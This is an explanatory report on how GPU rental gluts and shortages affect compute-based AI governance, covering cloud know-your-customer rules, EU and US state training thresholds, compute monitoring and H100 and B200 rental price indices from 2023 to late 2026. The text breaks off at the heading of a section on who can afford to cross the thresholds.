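# How a Compute Glut or a Compute Shortage Changes the Effectiveness of Compute-Based AI Governance

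## What compute-based governance is, and what a glut or a shortage would change

Compute-based governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. Training, the process that builds a large AI model, uses thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working together on one enormous calculation. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, also requires chips. Governments have adopted or proposed rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are, attach legal duties to very large training runs, and collect information on where the biggest AI workloads run.

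Researchers made most of the case for these tools in 2023 and 2024, when chips were scarce and even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. Since then, the market has moved toward both surplus and shortage. It is still unclear whether the tools work better when compute is plentiful and cheap or when it is scarce and rationed, because no scheme has yet been in place for a full market cycle.

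### Why compute is governable

The standard form of the argument for compute-based governance comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper derives four properties of compute from this difference.

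Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows on satellite images. But an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it.

Compute is also excludable. People have to own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut the user off. Nobody can cut people off from a published idea in the same way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

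Compute is also quantifiable. Chips have a rated speed, and cloud companies bill by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, meaning 30 per cent of that peak, it performs about 10^18 operations an hour. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations, or FLOP. At that rate, a run of this size takes roughly 94 million GPU-hours, which is more than six months on the 20,000-chip cluster.

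Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs, and a few large firms dominated cloud services.

Not all of these properties respond to the market. Quantifiability is unaffected, because a run of 94 million GPU-hours is the same size at any rental price. Detectability barely changes within a market cycle, since a data centre keeps its substation and cooling plant whether or not it has customers. One year of high prices is also not enough for a newcomer to build a chip factory.

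A cloud company that turns a customer away excludes that customer from rented compute only if no competitor will rent out the same kind of chips. Refusing costs the company almost nothing when other customers are waiting, but it costs the whole rent when the chips would otherwise sit idle. Sastry and colleagues warn more generally that cloud companies have a "profit incentive to overgrant access" and recommend that regulators decide who gets access, with the companies carrying out the decision.

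Concentration among sellers can change just as quickly. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* describes how neoclouds, firms that do little except rent out AI chips, can enter the market more easily than traditional cloud companies because they do not have to build a full range of software services. A boom or a slump can therefore rearrange the part of the supply chain that deals with customers, where most of the proposed rules would apply.

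### Three tools, and the cloud company's part in them

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer is doing, before or while serving them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a version for AI. The provider would identify a company and its ultimate owners once the company's compute use nears a set amount, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. It would not have to look at the customer's code or data, because its billing records already show the number of chip-hours.

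Nobody knows in advance how much compute a customer will use in total. In the appendix to their paper, Egan and Heim reply that providers already know about the big orders, because GPUs are scarce and customers have to request them ahead of time, and because orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team. This was a fair description of 2023, but it assumes that GPUs are scarce. A customer who can pick up thousands of idle chips on demand may never speak to a salesperson. Providers would then have to rely on continuous metering, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Metering works in any market, but only within one provider. An AI developer could split an order among several clouds, just as bank customers learned to split their cash deposits to stay under a $10,000 reporting line. How well splitting works depends partly on how many clouds there are.

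A training threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. The EU and some US states have written such thresholds into law. The definition doesn't include price, but price determines how many developers can afford to train above the threshold. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below it remain safe. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes training compute from the extra compute a developer uses each time the finished model handles a request. This extra compute can improve the model's performance but doesn't count towards the training total. Cheap compute should make improving models this way more attractive.

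Compute monitoring means collecting information on who runs large AI workloads, where, and how large they are. The information can come from public estimates, compulsory reports by cloud companies and developers, a registry that tracks each chip from factory to owner, or technical methods that identify a type of workload without exposing its contents. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes monitoring easier. But he adds that tracking a large share of this computing power is not enough if the untracked remainder is big enough to host a dangerous training run.

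All of these tools rely on the companies that run the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, divide that work into four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft, with guards and locks as well as cybersecurity.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about who used how much compute.
- As a verifier, it actively checks identities, and some properties of the workload, against the rules.
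- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break them.

Reporting to the government is a separate duty that a law may add. Heim and colleagues also include companies that use their own chips, so that a technology firm could not exempt itself by declaring that it has no customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* is still the usual source of vocabulary. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopts the same roles and observes that a provider able to enforce a state's export controls could equally monitor a shared public pool of compute.

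Market conditions should affect these roles unevenly. A cloud company keeps records so it can bill its customers, and it pays for security because they would leave otherwise. Verification and enforcement can lose it sales, so any damage from a glut is most likely to occur there.

Keeping records of compute use does not ensure that anyone checks them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. Amazon presumably had the billing data, but according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

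### Price, availability and the number of sellers

A compute glut is a period when rentable AI chips sit idle and providers cut prices or relax their terms to rent them out. A compute shortage is a period when demand exceeds rentable capacity, so providers ration it by price, queue, contract length or choice of customer. Both terms combine three quantities that need to be treated separately. Price is what a GPU-hour costs. Availability is whether a customer can get the amount they want, when they want it, in one connected block. The number of independent sellers determines how many other companies a customer can try after one refuses.

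The spot price of chips, which is the price of renting them by the hour with no commitment, can understate how tight supply is for the AI laboratories that regulators care about. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in 2026 that these laboratories cannot rely on the spot market because they need very large blocks of chips and security for their models. Google reportedly rents 110,000 GPUs from the rocket company SpaceX for $900 million a month, which Patel puts at about twice the spot price.

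When sellers ration compute by choosing among customers, the rationing hardly shows in prices. The commentator Anton Leicht argues that when capacity is short, each new customer for the most advanced AI models is expensive to serve, and the cost of complying with rules in a new market becomes a reason to leave that customer out. The same reasoning should apply to a company renting out chips. If it has a waiting list, it can be selective about its customers, though it may well select them for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

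The number of companies selling compute can grow while compute becomes scarcer, as it did in 2026. Burch and Margulies (2026), writing on the research site of the investment firm Contrary, call compute the main bottleneck in the AI race and find that most of it comes from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) and established neoclouds. They also describe a wave of much smaller entrants, including a whiskey importer. The best-known is Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers, which sold its shoe business for $39 million, renamed itself NewBird AI and, as Fortune (2026) reported, lined up $50 million in funding. According to The Next Web's *Allbirds sold its shoe business for $39 million*, the company plans to buy GPUs and lease them to developers who cannot find any elsewhere.

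Fifty million dollars is a small sum in this market, less than two days of Google's reported rent to SpaceX. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) counted more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, but such a count gives a sneaker company the same weight as Amazon. The new entrants do give a refused customer more sellers to try. So a shortage can leave many small sellers in business while a few giants hold nearly all the chips. A glut can also be concentrated in a few firms. If several hyperscalers overbuild and cut their prices, the small companies that borrowed to buy chips may fail, leaving the market with fewer sellers than before the slump.

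Whether the number of sellers or the number of owners matters depends on the governance tool. A KYC rule has to cover every seller a customer could use to assemble a large order. A monitoring scheme aimed at the largest training runs can concentrate on the few owners able to host one, unless developers learn to spread a single run across many sites. Techniques for doing so are improving. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that they may let more actors train advanced models, but that hyperscalers will probably stay ahead, since a distributed run needs at least as much compute and hyperscalers can adopt the same techniques. The OECD treats AI infrastructure as several connected markets, from chip design to cloud services, and the number of cloud sellers can grow while one or two firms still manufacture the chips.

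### The cycle and the long-run fall in cost

Rents go up and down. The cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability has so far mostly gone down, and it is easy to mistake one movement for the other. The relation between them is simple arithmetic:

cost of a training run = (FLOP needed × price of a GPU-hour) ÷ FLOP performed per GPU-hour

A glut or a shortage changes the price of a GPU-hour. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, and better chips perform more FLOP in an hour. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even the low end of that range outweighs the effect of the price cycle. Patel reported that spot prices in 2026 had risen more than 40 per cent from their February low. If prices rise 40 per cent over a year while the compute needed falls threefold,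 the same capability costs less than half as much at the end of the year, so the shortage slows the decline in cost but does not reverse it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly observes that the cost of running models at a given capability falls fast.

Long-run trends are a problem for compute governance in any market. Sastry and colleagues argue that it works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when a unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They think long-run trends are slowly weakening all of these conditions. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that compute becomes harder to detect and harder to deny to people as a given capability requires less power and money. So if a rule becomes less effective during a glut, the glut may have contributed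 little to the change.

The trend helps large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of developers getting more capability from the same compute. More developers can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and the developers who already spend the most can reach a higher one (the performance effect). The number of actors to watch may stay small for a long time if the main concern is the most capable models, but it can only grow if the concern is a fixed dangerous capability.

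The present shortage may not be part of an ordinary cycle. Patel argues that the compute available to AI laboratories grows about threefold a year and cannot easily grow faster, while each chip brings in more revenue as models get smarter, so prices could climb for years before compute becomes cheap again. He admits that predictions of scarcity have often been wrong. If this one is right, the regulators who designed their rules around scarce chips in 2023 will have benefited from a longer shortage than they had reason to expect.

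### The predictions

A shortage would seem to help oversight and a glut to hurt it. In a shortage, sellers can turn away suspicious-looking customers while losing little revenue, and a few large owners hold most of the chips. In a glut, sellers with idle machines have a strong incentive not to vet their customers.

A shortage could also make compute governance less effective, because scarcity raises the reward for getting around the rules. Sastry and colleagues report that US restrictions on chip exports to China were followed by smuggling, greater use of chips that the controls did not cover, and renting through the cloud. Cheap legal rental might keep people where a provider can see them. Nobody can meter or shut off a smuggled chip, but a provider can meter rented compute and shut it off at any time, as Heim and Egan stress in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*.

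The disagreement is about whether it matters more that a glut tempts sellers to break the rules or that a shortage tempts buyers to. Theory does not settle this, and the answer could well differ between governance tools.

| Tool | In a glut | In a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| KYC rules | **Weaker:** sellers with idle chips skip checks, and a refused customer tries the next one. **Rival:** cheap legal rental removes the reason to smuggle, so more users pass through the checks. | **Stronger:** sellers can choose their customers, and large orders go through sales teams. **Rival:** refused buyers pay well for false names and middlemen, and inexperienced new sellers enter. |
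| Training thresholds | **Weaker:** more developers can afford to cross the line, which stretches regulators, and cheap inference adds capability that the line misses. **Rival:** developers train bigger models instead of economising, so the dangerous ones land above the line. | **Stronger:** few developers can afford to cross the line, and regulators can watch each of them closely. **Rival:** costly compute pushes developers towards efficient methods that produce capable models below the line. |
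| Compute monitoring | **Weaker:** unwanted chips pass at a discount to small owners whom nobody tracks. **Rival:** users give up their own hardware and rent from large, known data centres. | **Stronger:** a few large owners hold most of the chips, so a few reports cover most of the activity. **Rival:** those owners keep the chips for their own use, where no outside provider keeps records, and high prices pay for hidden clusters. |

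## The rental market for AI chips, 2023 to December 2026

Most price histories of this market follow the Nvidia H100, the chip AI developers were queuing for in 2023. Its rent averaged $6.62 an hour across cloud companies in the second half of that year, according to the price history published with the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has tracked rents since 2023. Popular accounts often put the 2023 rent near $8 an hour, which looks too high for an average, though some provider may well have charged that much to rent by the hour. Customers who signed up for a year paid less than half that, between $2.65 and $3.30 an hour.

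The table gives the firm's H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can leave at any time. The one-year prices assume the customer pays a quarter of the bill in advance.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
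| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | none available | 2.00–2.70 |

### The slide to $1.70 and the shortage of 2026

The middle of the one-year range fell from about $3 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a buyers' market at the end of that decline. Cloud companies had plenty of chips to rent out, and several would compete for the same customer. They cared more about keeping the chips rented than about the price, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation might soon make the older ones hard to rent.

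H100 rents fell partly because the chip was ageing. By 2025 it was competing with chips that did the same work much more cheaply, so its rent would probably have fallen even if every data centre had been full.

H100 rental prices rose after October 2025, although most observers had expected them to keep falling. Demand held up in late 2025, partly because companies were adopting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips. In January 2026, the price of memory chips rose sharply. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. By March, H100s, H200s (the same chip with more memory) and Blackwell B200s were almost impossible to rent for any length of contract, and the one-year H100 price had reached $2.35, nearly 40 per cent above its October low.

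A price of $2.35 is not high for this market. It is also the middle of the one-year range for spring 2024, when rents were falling. But chips had become harder to find. SemiAnalysis, which both tracks and arranges rentals, looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order for an AI developer. Half the providers it asked had no capacity at all. Customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September, and some tenants were splitting up their clusters and subletting the pieces.

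Sellers could now ask for larger advance payments and longer contracts, and pick customers whose start and end dates suited them. This fits the prediction that a shortage lets sellers choose whom they serve, but SemiAnalysis describes only commercial reasons for their choices.

H100 rents rose a little further after March. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that they reached $2.94 on 25 May, according to an index of completed rentals published by the company Ornn. They then fell by 3 to 9 per cent. Another index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. Neither figure is a one-year contract price, so they can't be added directly to the last column of the table.

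Rental prices for the newer chips seem to have risen much more. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the B200 was $3.68 in April. Ornn's B200 index was $9.07 in late November, even after a fall.

By autumn, short contracts had become very expensive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared disclosed contracts and found that CoreWeave was earning about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at other companies paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

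SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that ratio, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the long ones between $2.30 and $4.45. The conversion is rough because companies count megawatts differently and the contracts cover different chips. Sellers may also have signed some of the long contracts before rents rose. Even so, a developer that needed chips quickly and could not commit to five years was paying two to four times as much as one that could make that commitment.

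### The turn in late November 2026

At the end of November, several reports suggested that supply had caught up with demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary of its findings by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 per cent below the average October price.

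The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who believed some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use and were quietly looking for others to take them.

Cailian Press attributes the fall partly to new US export rules, which left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market, and partly to weaker demand as borrowing became more expensive and data-centre construction was delayed. If servers are unsold because of construction delays, they are a poor measure of idle compute, because nobody can rent them until there is a data centre to run them in.

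*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報 [Liberty Times, Taiwan], 2026). It also told them that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering these chips from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 per cent below the $6.53 that H200s were then fetching on Ornn's index.

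SpaceX's new price for small clusters is close to what its biggest customers pay. Google reportedly pays SpaceX rent that works out to roughly $11 per GPU-hour, and before the cut, small customers paid about a third more. A Chinese market-news account, SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, interprets the difference as a scarcity premium that has now almost disappeared. It adds that SpaceX has more reason than most to cut prices early, because its leases are short and it expects a large delivery of next-generation chips in 2027.

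A single customer can release a lot of compute into this market. If 50,000 chips as fast as an H100 ran at 30 per cent utilisation, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eleven weeks. Anthropic may be able to hand back more than 50,000 chips. According to the Liberty Times's report on its share prospectus, the fixed periods on some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

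Most of the evidence that the rental market has turned traces back to The Information, SemiAnalysis and Ornn, so it is weaker than the number of headlines suggests. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later confirmed the price cut. Neither company had confirmed Anthropic's decision when the Liberty Times reported it, and the reason was unclear. A developer might return older chips because it needs less compute or because it has found better ones.

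Some rents rose again in late November. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rent rose 4.7 per cent to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose, and only the B300, the most expensive of the four, got cheaper. A B200 still cost more than twice its April price. The two prices come from different indices, but different methods alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. On this evidence, the market was easing from a severe shortage, and it is too early to call it a glut.

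### How the indices are built and why they disagree

In the middle of October 2026, renting an H100 cost either $2.74 or $3.53 an hour, depending on the index. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the lower figure is an average of completed rentals at neoclouds, weighted towards larger rentals, while the higher is the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices from 34 providers. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, because the data and the dates differ slightly. But a gap of 29 per cent in the same week is unsurprising, since large customers negotiate discounts and very few customers may pay the advertised price.

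Contract length matters even more. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' price range for one-year contracts rose 38 per cent, while its composite index for the same chip fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite alone therefore did not show the shortage.

This happens because providers usually set a fixed price for on-demand chips and keep it for months. When demand rises, the chips run out first and the price changes later, if at all. In the table, the on-demand price stays the same from October to January, and by March no on-demand chips are left to rent. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of on-demand chips in use as a better guide to short-term demand than the price.

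The way SemiAnalysis builds the composite smooths prices further. Every hour, the firm collects at most one price from each provider and averages them, giving more weight to hyperscalers than to neoclouds and marketplaces. The software rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and if a provider's price is missing, it uses the last accepted one for a limited time. For the H100, the firm also blends in its survey of contract prices, but phases in each new survey result gradually. These are sensible precautions against bad data, but they also make the index slow to reflect a sudden shortage.

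The one-year index is based on a survey instead. Each month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, takes the middle half of their answers as its range, and checks the result against actual deals, including some that it arranged. The survey covers the kind of contract that accounts for most rental spending. However, outsiders cannot check the answers, and SemiAnalysis does business with the people it surveys.

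Prices also vary by type of seller. CCIR, a little-known publisher of compute prices, sorted H100 offers in April 2026 by type of service. The median price was $6.52 for a top-tier hyperscale deployment, $3.59 for a dedicated cluster and $2.69 for a marketplace listing. CCIR had only four, seven and nine observations respectively, so the exact figures mean little. The order makes sense, though, because the cheapest grade comes with less support and a greater risk of interruption. An index that gives hyperscalers more weight will therefore be higher than one based on neoclouds, even if no price has changed.

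Ornn's H200 price of $6.53 in late November is more than double the $2.74 that a different index recorded for the H100 five weeks earlier. The H200's extra memory alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, but the two indices may be measuring different kinds of rental. Following one index over time is therefore safer than combining several.

Financial firms are trying to standardise these prices. At the start of December 2026, S&P Global's commodity-pricing business, Platts, introduced 16 daily prices covering four Nvidia chips, with separate prices for on-demand chips and for cheaper ones that the provider can take back (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents. Each contract represents a month's rent for one GPU and is settled in cash, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*.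 A developer could use such a contract to protect itself against rising rents, but it would receive money rather than access to chips.

### Large clusters and small ones

All of these indices average together chips in large clusters and chips in small ones, a difference that matters for AI governance. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results continually, so they need very fast links. Serving a finished model depends much less on such links, because one server or a small group can handle each request. A hundred small clusters are therefore a poor substitute for one large one for training, unless the developer has mastered distributing training across clusters.

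In a post on X on 28 November, shortly after the news of SpaceX's price cuts, Musk said that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

A December report, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), contains a second figure, from Gavin Baker, an investment manager who put money into Nvidia early on. He said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough capacity, even when they offered more than November's prices. The two figures can both be right, because Musk's limit of 5,000 applied only to clusters that do not need fast links. A 2,000-chip cluster could well be cheap without fast links and hard to find with them.

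Musk's company rents out large clusters and Baker invests in technology professionally, so both stand to gain financially if customers believe that large clusters are scarce. Price indices are little help in checking the claim because the largest leases are privately negotiated, mostly with AI laboratories, according to SemiAnalysis. These leases run for four or five years and cover 50 megawatts or more. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the compute on to a laboratory, so the contract doesn't name the actual user.

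The known details of individual deals do not settle the matter. SpaceX was offering the 50,000 H200s, a very large block, at a discount. This is evidence against a general shortage of large clusters, although the chips are older and would not be available until 2027. The reported fall in multi-year rents also seems to weaken Musk's claim. But the price of a five-year lease depends partly on what people expect compute to be worth in 2030, so long leases can get cheaper because people expect a surplus later, even while large clusters are hard to find today.

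If Musk and Baker are right, large buyers are now worse off than small ones, the reverse of spring 2026. In the spring, some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and buyers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at any time. The AI laboratories had reserved their capacity long in advance and were renewing their old leases, which kept those chips off the market. By December, small customers were getting discounts, and buyers of large, fast clusters were complaining.

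The rental market can therefore have a glut of small clusters and a shortage of large ones at the same time. When only small clusters are cheap, sellers should face more pressure to skip KYC checks on small customers, while developers planning the large training runs that thresholds and monitoring are aimed at still have to wait for capacity.

### What prices reveal about access

A regulator can best judge how easily a developer could rent enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP by looking at how far ahead sellers have rented out new capacity and how large a connected block anyone is offering. The hourly price of an H100 is almost irrelevant. In March 2026 the composite index was flat, yet a newcomer would have had to wait until late summer for new capacity. In late November the indices were falling, but it mattered more that one seller had a 50,000-chip cluster to rent out.

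Small-cluster prices are a better guide to how easily a buyer can split an order among several sellers to avoid attention. These prices are falling, which suggests that such a buyer will find willing sellers more easily than in the spring. Startups that sublet their surplus servers also give the buyer more sellers to choose from.

The price data do not show which customers providers accepted or turned away, because the indexes record only advertised prices or the prices of completed rentals. The October figure of $2.74 would look the same whether providers had examined every customer or none. To learn whether providers still turn doubtful customers away when rents fall, a regulator would need their records of refusals and the share of their chips that was idle at the time.

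## Training thresholds in the EU and US states, priced at glut and shortage rates

Rental prices affect a training threshold in one direct way, by determining what a developer pays to reach it. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
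| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

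### The duties above the line

The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

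The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and there has been pressure to raise it for more than a year. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). CCIA, a technology lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposed reform of the Act left an "outdated compute threshold" in place. The EU adopted that reform in 2026, and the text on the European Commission's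 *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July, still has 10^25.

The Commission could change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

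California's law has two tiers of requirements (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers who train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

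New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, which aligned its definitions with California's, in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed in July with a law that uses the same thresholds and requires a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the main difference from the other two states.

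Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. They may not last, because a federal bill discussed in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) would override state AI laws. But Congress had already rejected that idea twice by April, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

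### The rental cost of reaching a threshold

The cost of renting enough compute to reach a threshold follows from four numbers:

rental cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × chip utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million. The earlier estimate of 94 million GPU-hours for the larger run was based on 30 per cent utilisation.

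Reaching the EU threshold costs about $12 million at $1.70 an hour, the one-year rental price at the bottom of the market in October 2025. It costs about $20 million at $2.88 an hour, a rate between the H100 rents of May and October 2026.

| Chip and hourly rent | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $1.70 (October 2025) | $12 million | $119 million |
| H100 at $2.88 (mid-2026) | $20 million | $202 million |
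| H100 at $6.62 (average, late 2023) | $46 million | $465 million |
| B200 at $3.68 (April 2026) | $11 million | $114 million |
| B200 at $9.52 (late November 2026) | $29 million | $294 million |

The B200 figures assume a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second and the same utilisation. In April, reaching either threshold cost less on the newer chip. By November the same run on B200s cost about two and a half times as much, although the two prices come from different indices.

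The assumed utilisation of 40 per cent is slightly optimistic. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 30.8 million H100-hours for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 per cent utilisation. At that utilisation, a run costs about a seventh more than the table shows. The table's costs are still of the right order of magnitude. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP at "tens of millions of Euros", and the formula gives $33 million at the composite H100 price of spring 2024.

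These figures leave out staff, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments, so a developer's total cost is much larger. They also apply only if the developer can get enough chips. A developer would need about 3,250 connected H100s to finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and about 32,500 for a 10^26 FLOP run.

### New York's abandoned dollar test

The laws set their thresholds in operations, so changes in rental prices affect who can afford to cross a threshold but not which models are above it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold whether its developer paid $24 million or $40 million for the compute.

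New York nearly adopted a rule that also depended on the price of compute. The original RAISE Act covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). On B200s, a run just above 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million only if each GPU rents for more than about $3.24 an hour. April's price was $3.68, so a 12 per cent discount would have exempted the model.

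The original bill from the New York State Senate also had a $5 million compute-cost threshold for distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. A developer that distilled a covered model using 2.8 million H100-hours would spend $8 million on compute at $2.88 an hour, so the bill would apply. At $1.70 an hour, the compute would cost $4.8 million and the same model would be exempt. A glut would therefore have reduced the bill's coverage while allowing more developers to afford training.

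The amended text contains neither dollar test, although Levi and colleagues still attribute the $100 million one to New York. It keeps a revenue test in dollars, but cheap chips do not exempt anyone from it because it depends on what a developer earns.

### Who can afford to cross

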